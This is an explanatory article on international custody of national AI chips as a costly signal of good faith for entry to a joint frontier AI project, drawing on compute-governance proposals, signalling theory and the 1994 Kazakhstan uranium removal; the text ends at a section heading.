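# Placing national AI chips in international custody as a costly signal of good faith

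## What it means to place AI chips in international custody

Under international custody of AI chips, a state hands the processors behind its largest AI systems to a body it does not control, with agreed rules about who may use them and when they are returned. No government is known to have done this. The idea applies when several states own and run a frontier AI programme together (a joint project) and another state with its own chips (the entrant) asks to join. The founding members, who decide on admission, would turn a competitor into a partner by accepting, but they would have to worry that the entrant will take home the project's research and its share of the benefits while secretly running a parallel programme. By handing over its chips, the entrant would give up the main thing such a programme needs, a sacrifice that a state planning to cheat should be reluctant to make.

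Joint projects on this scale have been proposed but not carried out. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, outlines one in which the United States, its allies and their companies would carry out the largest training runs together. Agreements with adversaries are the last stage of the proposal.

### Why chips, and not algorithms

Epoch AI's *AI chips* defines an AI chip as specialised hardware for the heavy computation needed to train and run advanced models. Nvidia designs most of them. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, counts Nvidia's later GB200 as about 2.5 units.

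Developers install the chips in data centres, which supply the power, cooling and fast network links. These data centres can be very large. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the hardware for xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, cost $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts, enough power for 250,000 households. If growth continued at the same rate, the leading system in mid-2030 would need two million chips and nine gigawatts.

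Such numbers are based on how long a training run would take on a given number of chips. Engineers measure a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations used to adjust a model's parameters. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed in a low-precision format, would need 7.3 days for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴. According to Belfield, regulators have tended to begin extra scrutiny at 10²⁶ FLOP. On the same assumptions, a run of that size would take the sixteen chips 200 years. A developer would need nearly 12,000 chips to finish it in a hundred days, even with no losses from linking them together.

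Chips are a natural thing to ask a state to hand over. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, argues that frontier development requires large amounts of computing power, and that outsiders can monitor computing clusters more easily than data or algorithms. An inspector can read a chip's serial number, seal the rack and follow the truck that carries it. An algorithm is a file or an idea in a researcher's head, so a state that hands over a copy still has the original. Chips are also hard to replace secretly. Belfield notes that each product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

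Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After three years at that pace, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could do work that took 27,000 on the day of the handover. A chip count that satisfied the founding members at admission would therefore not satisfy them indefinitely.

### Export control, monitoring, consolidation and custody

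Discussions of AI chips often fail to distinguish four policies that govern who may have the chips and what the holders may do with them.

| Measure | Where the chips stand | Who decides what runs on them |
|---|---|---|
| Export control | Outside the target state, which may not buy them | The supplier and its permitted customers |
| Monitoring in place | Wherever the owner installed them | The owner, with outsiders watching |
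| Consolidation | In declared sites, normally in the owner's country | The owner, within limits that inspectors check |
| Custody | At a site under the custodian's control, at home or abroad | The custodian, under agreed rules |

For an entrant, the most important distinction is between consolidation and custody. A government whose chips are consolidated at a declared site on its own soil can expel the inspectors and start a forbidden training run the same day. Everyone would know, but the run would already be under way. Under custody, the government would first have to get the chips back from another party.

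The custodian might be an international agency or a board on which both the entrant and the founding members sit. The host state is the state where the site is located, which may or may not be the entrant. Custody need not change who owns the chips. Compute escrow is a stricter form of custody, in which the parties agree beforehand on the conditions under which the chips will be returned home, kept where they are or forfeited.

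Moving chips abroad does not by itself stop their owner from using them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. These arrangements were open and legal, even though US export rules kept the same firms from buying restricted chips for use at home. Shipping an entrant's chips abroad therefore achieves little if the entrant keeps unrestricted remote access to them. An entrant could also surrender every chip it owns and continue to rent chips from others.

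### Who would hold the chips under the published plans

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an agreement to halt the race to superintelligence, and they mention a joint project only as something that might follow the halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and gather up the chips to make the ban enforceable. Each party would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025) and move it into facilities declared to an international technical body. Each party would also file a register of the chips' locations, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval, and inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified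 its destruction. A custodian could adopt most of these rules unchanged.

Under the MIRI draft, chips would stay in their home countries. Large data centres would remain where they are and in private ownership, and only the owners of small clusters might have to move their hardware into a bigger centre and use it remotely. The draft's closest provision to custody is a remote deactivation clause, which would let the coalition's Executive Council (at first only the United States and China) switch chips off without possessing them if it could not verify compliance.

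Scher and colleagues are also sceptical of voluntary submission, which is what an entrant would be offering. They argue that some states would refuse and that even willing states would not believe one another, with China and the United States each assuming that the other was hiding chips. The same doubt applies to admission, because a handover shows that the entrant gave up some chips but not how many it kept.

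In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a second plan, "Plan A", in *AI 2040*, which presents it as a recommendation rather than a forecast. The fullest short account is Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text. Under the plan, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres ("whitesites") that the other side's auditors may inspect. Companies continue to train and sell their models there, and each country's chips stay in its own data centres. Other countries join later, roughly as observers. Their rewards for following the rules include data centres on their own territory, so chips would move into a newcomer's territory, whereas custody would move them out.

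Alexander reports that the project expects to track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, and concludes that each government could be confident of having at least that share of the other's chips under audit. But the project's own estimate is a share of the world's computing power. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post by the project, quotes the estimate from the project's supplement on covert programmes. It gives an 80 percent interval, assuming competent execution by both China and the United States. Within that interval, a Chinese diversion effort starting a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI-relevant computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The top of the range leaves 98.6 percent, so Alexander's number seems to be a fair rounding of a bad case for the world as a whole. It does not apply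 to a single country, because a state that had a tenth of the world's chips and hid 1.4 percent of the world total would have hidden 14 percent of its own.

The remainder is also large in absolute terms. The commenter gives the median estimate as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which, according to the project's reply, makes no allowance for detection. By comparison, the largest AI data centre in May 2025 reportedly had around 200,000 H100s.

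Alexander calls the arrangement "trustless", meaning that it should hold even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman disputes this in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that the parties would still have to trust the opening declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes, and that many of the verification systems do not exist yet. Custody would reduce the reliance on monitoring hardware, since a custodian has less need to monitor chips remotely when it holds them, but the parties would have to trust the opening declarations just as much.

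Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is less demanding. It is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only states that comply with the safeguards of an international AI agency may import large quantities of advanced chips. These states buy their own chips and keep them on their own soil, subject to a registry, chain-of-custody rules (an unbroken record of who held each chip, where and when) and random audits. The agreement pressures states to comply by withholding new chips from those that don't. Advanced chips become outdated within years or even months, so a state that loses access to new ones soon falls behind the frontier.

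These plans leave so much to the owner that custody may be unnecessary if founding members can monitor the entrant's chips where they are. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify compliance with rules for AI development in data centres within a few years, given a serious effort to build and install special monitoring hardware. However, Scher and colleagues expect on-chip security that could withstand a capable state to take another two to five years, and they think inspectors will need physical access until then. Custody looks most useful during that period. It might also be useful afterwards if the founding members trusted the monitoring equipment but doubted that the entrant would leave it switched on.

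### The missing escrow design

The closest published idea to compute escrow appears in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could show other countries that it is holding back in AI. One option is to transfer resources to a third party, which would return them only if the United States keeps its commitments. Money locked away indefinitely is useless, but an owner can still use chips remotely. The United States could therefore place a large stock of its chips in a country where it has little power and continue to train and run models on them.

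The paper describes two serious difficulties. First, the gains from powerful AI may be so large that putting any amount of hardware a government would agree to in escrow would hardly affect its choices. Second, a state with powerful AI might be able to steal the resources back. The first difficulty seems less severe for an entrant, because its chips may be most of what it has and it would have to compete from behind if it were not admitted. It would still apply to an entrant that thought it could win alone.

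*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses another arrangement similar to custody, a data centre that rival states would all trust, possibly newly built in a neutral country. It would re-run samples of AI work to check them against what the developer declared, so it would not hold a national stock of chips. Even for this modest facility, any firm in the supply chain might have planted a hidden vulnerability, and according to the paper, building mutual confidence in the hardware could take years of collaboration.

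No one appears to have published a full escrow design for an entrant, covering the custodian, the host state, what the entrant may run in the meantime, and what happens to the chips if admission fails. Anyone drafting one today would have to combine parts of the plans above with nuclear practice and infer the rest. In the nuclear cases, Kazakhstan in 1994 and Libya in 2004 let foreign governments take away sensitive material and equipment.

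### Whether counting chips means watching everyone

All of these schemes need a record of who has chips, and critics of Plan A have called its version a "global panopticon". One commenter on Astral Codex Ten imagined American immigration agents with a larger budget and new orders to hunt for illegal data centres, training alongside the Chinese police, and doubted that they would keep false accusations rare. Another asked who would control the permitted pace of AI progress, and what would stop them from creating scarcity for their own profit.

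Alexander's reply, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten), compares the rules with those for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and bulk buyers register and submit to inspections, and most other people never notice. AI chips should be easier to control, because there are fewer factories and the companies are bigger. An H100 costs about $40,000, so people don't have them in their laptops, and training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. Alexander guesses that the chip industry would move from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of regulatory burden among American industries. He concedes that the rules would also ban training new open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) and might include a temporary tax on consumer hardware if production grew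 towards twice its current level.

Scher and colleagues address the objection more directly. They accept that a government could abuse centralised chips and monitored research, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.

The comparison with medicines is persuasive for registered factories and data centres but weaker for the search for unregistered chips. In that search, Scher and colleagues would have the authorities go through sales and financial records, interview technicians and call in law enforcement where they suspect concealment. An entrant's handover raises few civil liberties questions, since most of the chips would come out of large, well-known buildings, but showing that it kept none back raises many, because the authorities would be investigating the entrant's own citizens.

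### What each side has to fear

An entrant could hand over its chips and then fail to get in, or get in and be expelled two years later while the custodian still holds the chips. Chips age even under an honest custodian, so they could lose most of their value during a long dispute over their return. Meanwhile, the entrant's companies, universities and ministries would still need computing power. Many of the chips may not belong to the state. Scher and colleagues note that the US government could take private chips by eminent domain but would have to pay for them. An entrant may also worry about its secrets. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets, and Friedman warns that a rival may use inspections to collect intelligence.

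The founding members' main fear is residual compute, the computing power that the entrant can still use outside custody, whether from hidden chips, new purchases or rented data centres abroad. They also have reason to worry about the chips in custody. If the site is on the entrant's territory, the entrant's government could seize it and quickly put the working chips to use, whereas Scher and colleagues think that rebuilding from nothing might take a decade or more. *Additional research for Plan A* reports a similar criticism of Plan A from the researcher Tom Davidson, who says it piles up "dry tinder", meaning computing power held back from AI research that a state could redirect as soon as the rules collapsed. Chips from a distrusted state may also carry hidden vulnerabilities, which would matter a great deal if the joint project connected them to its network.

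An arrangement that addresses one of these fears can make another worse. A right to recover the chips on demand would protect the entrant from a custodian acting in bad faith, but it would also let a cheating entrant take its chips back whenever it wanted. Keeping the chips at a foreign site with a slow release procedure would protect the founding members, but an honest entrant would have very little to bargain with if those members changed their minds.

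## Why giving up chips could show good faith

The founding members learn very little from an entrant's promise that it has no secret AI programme, because a state with such a programme would promise the same thing. Economists and political scientists study this problem as costly signalling. When promises are this easy to make, the founding members can learn only from acts that a deceptive state would lose too much by copying. The main works on the subject deal with job applicants, military crises and commercial contracts, so applying them to AI chips requires inference.

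### Signals that only some senders can afford

An employer usually cannot tell in advance how productive an applicant will be. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked when education could reveal this, even if it taught the applicant nothing useful. In his example, low-productivity workers produce 1 unit of value and high-productivity workers produce 2. Reaching education level y costs low-productivity workers y and high-productivity workers y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a threshold k, and 1 to everyone else.

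A worker who doesn't study ends up with 1. Studying to the threshold k leaves a low-productivity worker with 2 − k, which is worse if k is above 1, and a high-productivity worker with 2 − k/2, which is better if k is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly.

The result depends on education being a greater burden for one kind of worker than for the other. When the burden is equal, Spence shows that everyone may still reach the threshold, because the employer assumes that anyone who hasn't is less productive. The requirement then persists even though it conveys no information. Handing over chips could likewise become a requirement that sincere and deceptive states both meet.

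The transfer can separate sincere entrants from deceptive ones only if a sincere entrant loses less from it than it gains from admission, and a deceptive entrant loses more. This is harder to arrange than in Spence's example because both entrants give up the same hardware, so the difference has to come from what each would have done with the chips. A sincere entrant means to do its frontier training inside the joint project, so it loses only the ordinary commercial and scientific use of its chips. A deceptive entrant also loses the secret national training it had planned.

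A country that hands over its chips gives up the hardware and its ordinary use. A deceptive country also gives up the secret programme that the handover prevents. The handover therefore shows good faith if admission is worth more to a sincere country than the hardware and its ordinary use, but worth less to a deceptive country than the hardware, its ordinary use and the secret programme combined.

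S depends on how far the handover stops the secret programme. If the deceptive state has hidden enough chips or can rent them abroad, S falls towards zero, and honest and deceptive states lose nearly the same amount by joining. B may also be larger than A, since a deceptive state would get the benefits of membership and also take the project's research home. But that research is worth less to a state without chips to run it on, so an effective handover lowers B as well as raising S.

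Spence also found that raising the threshold above the minimum uses up resources without improving the sorting. Founding members who want reassurance should therefore ask for the smallest transfer that a deceptive state would refuse to make. Finding one may be difficult if transfers can only be made in large amounts. If workers in Spence's example could get only one unit of education or three, no threshold would work, because one unit would not distinguish the productive workers and three would not be worth it to them. An entrant whose chips are all in two data centres could have the same problem.

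### What 100,000 chips would cost

Suppose the entrant hands over 100,000 H100-equivalents. The 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give works out at $31,250 per H100, so the chips are worth about $3.1 billion. If they lose their value evenly over five years, the entrant loses about $620 million a year from ageing alone. Scott Alexander's later figure of about $40,000 per H100 would raise the total to $4 billion and the annual loss to $800 million. But newer chips tend to offer more computing power per dollar, so replacing the same capacity with current hardware might cost less than either estimate.

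The assumed lifetime of the chips affects the annual loss more than the choice between these prices. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) says that operators replace chips and servers every three to six years. At the 2025 price, the loss would be about $1 billion a year with a three-year life and about $520 million with a six-year life.

The entrant also loses the work its chips would have done. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data centre and found that opening it a year late would cost a US operator about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of the data centre's lifetime value. They also report that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts in December 2025. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per GB200, a 100-megawatt site would hold about 125,000 H100-equivalents. The entrant's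 100,000 H100-equivalents would fill about 80 megawatts, so at the same rate a year's delay would cost about $440 million.

Together, the two come to roughly $1.06 billion a year, which is probably too low if the chips stand completely idle. The operator of a delayed data centre has usually not yet taken delivery of its chips, so it earns its revenue later, with hardware that is still new. Chips in custody are already ageing, and the revenue they miss is never recovered. In the same model, a 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, which is equivalent to about $1.9 billion a year for the entrant's 80 megawatts. This figure replaces the $1.06 billion rather than adding to it, because an owner pays for the hardware out of the revenue. If the entrant may use its chips while they are in custody, the cost falls well below both figures.

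At $1.06 billion a year, five years of custody would cost about $5.3 billion. If, for illustration, admission is worth $8 billion to either kind of entrant and the secret programme is worth $6 billion to the deceptive one, the sincere entrant gains $2.7 billion by joining. The deceptive entrant gives up $11.3 billion to gain $8 billion, so it should stay out.

With the same numbers, and if each state's loss rises in proportion to the number of chips it gives up, only the sincere state would join when the required transfer is between about 71,000 and 150,000 H100-equivalents. Below that range the deceptive state would join too, and above it neither would. In practice the loss would not rise so evenly. A state that owns 150,000 chips and needs 50,000 for its secret programme can give up the first 100,000 without harming the programme.

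### Four kinds of cost

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a government can send a costly signal. It can sink costs up front, as when it mobilises troops and spends money it can't recover whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands by making a public threat, because its own citizens will punish it for backing down. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands. One advantage is that a leader who keeps their word never faces the penalty for breaking it.

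Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two types differ in both timing and conditionality. Sunk costs fall in the present whatever the sender does later, while tied-hands costs fall in the future and depend on what it does. Varying timing and conditionality separately gives two more types. Instalment costs fall in the future whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad, which Quek puts at about $260 million a year. Reducible costs fall in the present, but the sender can recover them by doing what it said it would.

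Chip custody can include all four.

| Part of the arrangement | Kind of cost | When the entrant pays | Effect of later good conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing, shipping and reinstalling the chips | Sunk | At the handover | None |
| Lost use of the chips | Instalment | Every month in custody | None |
| Forfeiture after a proven breach | Tied hands | After the breach | The entrant pays nothing |
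| A deposit of chips that the entrant recovers by complying | Reducible | At the handover | The entrant gets its deposit back |

The largest of these costs is probably the lost use of the chips. An entrant with a right to recall its chips could stop bearing this cost, a weakness Quek identifies in some instalment costs. Quek suggests that such a signal may need tied hands to support it, which for custody could mean a penalty for early withdrawal.

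Forfeiture is a second way to make the transfer cost a deceptive state more than a sincere one. Suppose the founding members would catch a deceptive state half the time and wrongly convict a sincere one 5 percent of the time. With $3.1 billion of chips at stake, the forfeiture clause would cost the deceptive state about $1.6 billion in expectation and the sincere one about $160 million. The gap depends on how well the founding members can detect a secret programme, and holding the surrendered chips does little to help them detect one. If their inspectors did no better than chance, the clause would cost both states the same in expectation.

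*Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) argues that mobilising troops both sinks costs, because the expense can't be recovered, and ties a state's hands, because it makes the state more likely to win if war comes. Bluffing is possible in a model with both effects, although it does not occur in models with only one. Custody also combines different kinds of cost, so the founding members could not assume that its cost alone had ruled out every bluff.

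Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology applied the four types to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Their examples of instalment costs include accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres, which is closer to monitoring than to custody.

### Chips as a hostage

Handing over chips might deter an entrant from cheating even if it revealed nothing about the entrant's intentions. In the economics of contracts, a hostage is something valuable that one party places in another's power and will lose if it breaks the agreement. The hostage makes cheating less attractive and can compensate the victim. Willingness to offer a hostage may also reveal something about a party's intentions, since a party that expects to cheat expects to lose it.

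*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) distinguishes commitments of this kind from threats. Both usually involve specialised investments that the investor cannot undo, but threats are one-sided attempts to gain an advantage, whereas commitments support an exchange and involve reciprocal acts that protect the relationship. Custody as described so far is one-sided, because the entrant gives up billions of dollars of hardware and the founding members give up nothing until they admit the entrant. On Williamson's account, the founding members should also put something at risk, perhaps some of their own chips under the same custodian, or a payment that the entrant would keep if they rejected it without cause.

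Chips are also an awkward hostage because they are valuable to almost anyone who holds them. An ideal hostage, such as a family portrait, is precious to the party that gives it and useless to the party that holds it, so the holder has no motive to invent a breach. Founding members short of computing power might welcome an excuse to keep the chips. A rule that the custodian must destroy or lock away forfeited chips would remove that temptation, but it would also leave the founding members without compensation if the entrant really did cheat.

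### Reassurance when neither side trusts the other

States in a joint project have to worry about each other, whereas Spence's employer has nothing to fear from being misjudged by the applicant. A sincere entrant may hold back because it doubts the founding members. International relations scholars call the general problem the security dilemma, in which states with no hostile aims arm or hold back because they fear each other.

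*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) showed that costly signals can overcome the security dilemma if trustworthy states are willing to take greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy states are. Kydd developed the idea in a 2005 book, and *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) set out the model with numbers. In this model, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, observe the result, and then choose again. Each player may be benign or hostile, and only that player knows which.

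A benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperative partner. For a hostile player, these payoffs are reversed. Either type loses 1 if its partner exploits it and gets 0 if neither cooperates. A factor, α, multiplies the payoffs in the first round, so a small α means low stakes in that round.

Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is benign, and that in the first round benign players cooperate and hostile ones defect. A benign player who cooperates has a one-in-three chance of gaining 2α and a two-in-three chance of losing α. These cancel out, leaving a one-in-three chance of gaining 2 from cooperation in the second round, worth 2/3. Defecting would give it α/3 and no cooperation afterwards, so it prefers to cooperate as long as α is below 2.

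A hostile player who pretends to be benign expects to lose α/3 in the first round, where α is the size of the first step, and to gain 2/3 by exploiting its partner in the second. Defecting at once would get it 2α/3, which is better if α is above 2/3. If α is smaller, the hostile player will accept the first-round loss to get the larger gain later. If α is above 2, a benign player will be too afraid to cooperate. First-round behaviour therefore reveals each player's type when α is between 2/3 and 2.

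For any level of trust t below one half, the same calculation puts α between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t). Kydd concluded that some suitable first step exists however mistrustful the players are, and the formula confirms this. But the range narrows quickly as trust falls. When each side gives the other a one-in-ten chance of being benign, the first step must be between 0.20 and 0.25 of the final stakes. Founding members and an entrant that deeply distrusted one another would have to agree on a small first transfer and get its size almost exactly right, without knowing how much admission or a secret programme was worth to the other side.

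*Trust Building, Trust Breaking* (2009), on the enlargement of NATO, examines a conjecture by Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal that international institutions demand more in return for membership when states are uncertain about each other's preferences. If that holds for a joint AI project, the least trusted entrants would be asked for the most chips, although in Kydd's model they are the ones who need to start small.

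### How far a transfer should change minds

Perfect separation is unlikely, since the founding members would have to guess at the entrant's costs and some deceptive states would take the risk. Bayes' rule gives the belief they should hold after an imperfect signal. Suppose they start with a probability of 0.5 that the entrant is sincere. If sincere states would hand over their chips with probability 0.9 and deceptive ones with probability 0.2, the probability of sincerity after a transfer is

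(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82.

If deceptive states would make the transfer with probability 0.7, the result is only 0.56. The entrant pays the same billions in both cases, but the result is lower here because more deceptive states would pay them too. How many would do so depends largely on whether they could keep their secret programme.

If an entrant refused to transfer its chips, the founding members' belief that it was sincere would fall from 0.5 to 0.11 in the first case and to 0.25 in the second. The larger drop would badly hurt a sincere state that had good reasons for keeping its chips, such as hospitals and universities that depend on them.

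If founding members started lower, at 0.2, they would reach only 0.53 after the more informative transfer, which is hardly enough to justify sharing frontier research. Moving from 0.5 to 0.95 would require a transfer that sincere states were nineteen times as likely to make as deceptive ones. If 90 percent of sincere states would make it, fewer than 5 percent of deceptive states could be willing to.

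### Tests of costly signals

Yoder and Haynes ran Kydd's model as a laboratory game with 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. The computer paired players at random and told each player their own type and the chance (one third, one half or two thirds) that their partner was benign. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. Between rounds, players earned 50 cents for correctly guessing their partner's type.

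Costlier signals were more informative, as the theory predicts. When the first round was worth 0.2 times as much as the second, benign players sent fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative signals. When it was worth twice as much, they sent nearly 85 percent. These shares happen to be close to the 0.56 and 0.82 from the Bayes calculation, which suggests that its two cases roughly mark the range to expect between a weak signal and a strong one, at least among students playing for small sums. Players also updated their beliefs more after a costly signal than after a cheap one.

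Low trust reduced cooperation more than Kydd's model predicts. When players had a one-in-three chance of a benign partner, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. The narrow range of workable first steps may explain part of this, but Yoder and Haynes also found less cooperation than the model predicts when trust was high. They conclude that reassurance eases the security dilemma but does not remove it. Even if a joint project were well designed, some sincere candidates would probably stay out or fail to convince anyone.

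Quek tested the four types of cost in an online survey experiment with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory, then rated from 0 to 6 how likely it was to carry out the threat. The cost of the country's signal was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and each participant saw one type of cost at one level.

| Kind of cost | Rating at cost 0 | Rating at cost 2 | Rating at cost 10 |
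|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

At the lower cost of 2, only reducible costs made the threat more credible. The other three types made it no more credible than no cost, perhaps because people took a half-hearted effort as a sign of weak resolve. Instalment costs had the least effect, with no statistically significant difference between a cost of 0 and a cost of 10. Quek interprets this as people discounting costs the sender has yet to pay.

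If the same pattern held for custody, the founding members would be least impressed by the entrant's biggest sacrifice, losing the use of its chips month after month. They would be more impressed by a deposit that the entrant could recover by complying. But the experiment tested whether people believe threats of war, and they may judge promises of restraint differently. The participants were also members of the public, although Quek cites an earlier experiment in which elites responded to costly signals much as the public did.

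An earlier experiment by Quek, in which participants played for money, was less encouraging. Senders assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, so the signal was informative, but receivers were equally likely to back down with or without it. Founding members could likewise overlook a chip transfer that should have changed their minds.

The historical evidence is mixed as well. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen crises between great powers, which found little sign that fear of punishment by domestic audiences was decisive in any of them. But during the Cuban missile crisis, shortly before Nikita Khrushchev wrote to propose a peaceful settlement, he received a Soviet intelligence report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Quek counts the hospital order as a reducible cost, because the preparations would have been useful only if the United States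 had gone to war. Khrushchev also received other alarming reports that day, including one that US forces had gone on high alert, so nobody can say how much the hospital report influenced him.

### When the signal might fail

A rich state could easily afford to hand over 100,000 H100-equivalents, worth $3.1 billion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that America's largest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, and $3.1 billion is less than half a percent of that. Giving up the chips would therefore be weak evidence of a superpower's good faith, even though the same sum would strain a middle-sized country. The founding members could instead ask for a share of the entrant's computing power, large enough that the remainder couldn't support a secret frontier programme. For a very rich state that might mean most of its chips, and it could refuse for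 honest reasons.

States without large concentrations of AI chips have nothing to surrender, so they cannot send this signal. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known concentrations in operation. Such states may not need to send the signal, because cheating by them is less plausible, but the founding members would have to judge their good faith by other means.

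A signal also shows only what the sender intends at the time. A state that joined in good faith might change governments and start a secret programme three years later. If the founding members put the probability that a new member was sincere at 0.82 after the transfer, and a sincere member had a 5 percent chance each year of turning deceptive, that probability should fall to about 0.63 after five years without further evidence. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars now usually treat signalling and commitment as alternative ways for institutions to influence states. Custody can do both, and the commitment is the part that could survive a change of government, since the new leaders would also lose the chips if they cheated.

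That protection weakens as the chips age. On the five-year schedule, chips worth $3.1 billion at the handover would be worth $1.25 billion after three years and nothing after five. If the entrant stood to lose only the original chips, the penalty would be smallest when its intentions had had the most time to change. Further transfers could keep the penalty large, and each one would give the founding members new evidence of the entrant's intentions.

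Finally, the founding members may take the handover as a sign of weakness. Offensive realists, scholars who think states must assume the worst of one another, argue that restraint exposes a state to exploitation, so sincere states will seldom risk it. An entrant's rivals might conclude that it was desperate to join and offer it worse terms, and its officials may recall that Libya's leader fell to NATO-backed rebels some years after giving up a nuclear programme. The entrant also cannot count on anyone reading its signal carefully. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021), a study of Cold War signalling, describes policymakers as facing an overwhelming amount of often conflicting information.

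A reputation for weakness would hurt the entrant's bargaining position and also keep its chip transfer from showing good faith. If the founding members believe that its national programme was failing anyway, they should also believe that it had little to lose by giving up the chips. Even a deceptive state would then place little value on a secret programme, so the transfer would no longer distinguish it from an honest one. An entrant therefore has reason to offer its chips while its programme is still going well, which is also when its government will find it hardest to give them up.

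## Kazakhstan 1994: uranium removed by agreement

In November 1994 the United States flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium (HEU) out of Kazakhstan, with the Kazakh government's consent, in a secret operation called Project Sapphire. Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20 percent of it is the isotope U-235. The Kazakh material was about 90 percent U-235, which made it weapons-grade. Kazakhstan gave it up permanently and was paid, so this was a sale rather than custody. It is still a useful precedent for an AI chip transfer because a state voluntarily gave a foreign government the main ingredient of a weapons programme.

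### How the United States found out

The uranium had sat at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, in the eastern city of Ust-Kamenogorsk, since Soviet times. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*, the plant made fuel for the secret Alfa submarines, and its staff recorded quantities by hand in books. (The plant now houses an international reserve of low-enriched uranium.) RFE/RL published *Project Sapphire* in 2026, after Kazakhstan offered to store Iran's uranium there. It reports that the submarine project ended in 1981 and that Moscow had apparently forgotten the leftover fuel.

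Kazakh officials found the highly enriched uranium (HEU) in 1992 while assessing what the Soviet Union had left behind, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* (1995). By 1993 their government was preparing to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a state without nuclear weapons, which would open its facilities to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Kassenova (2022) writes in *Project Sapphire* that the government had no use for the material and worried about would-be nuclear states' interest in its facilities. The plant was almost bankrupt.

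Accounts differ on how the US embassy first learned of the uranium. In Kassenova's, the plant's director, Vitaly Mette, told the US diplomat Andy Weber and the ambassador, William Courtney, about it in September 1993 but did not reveal the amount or the enrichment. Weber's account, in Statecraft's *How to Secure Weapons-Grade Uranium*, begins with his car mechanic asking whether he wanted to buy some uranium. Months of dinners and a hunting trip with Mette followed, and in December an intermediary handed Weber a note that gave the quantity as 600 kg and the enrichment as 90 percent. Janet Bogue, who also served at the embassy, recalls in an oral history that Allegar introduces that Kazakhstan's science minister told one of her colleagues the secret after a day's skiing.

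These differences affect what the offer revealed. Kassenova writes that Kazakhstan's leaders made the decision and deliberately chose an informal messenger. Weber recalls that the offer felt like a black-market deal and that he had to move it into a channel between governments. Washington would have learned little about the government's plans from a factory director's attempt to raise money. The state's position became clear in February 1994, when President Nursultan Nazarbayev, on a visit to Washington, agreed to let an American expert inspect the plant.

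### The inspection of March 1994

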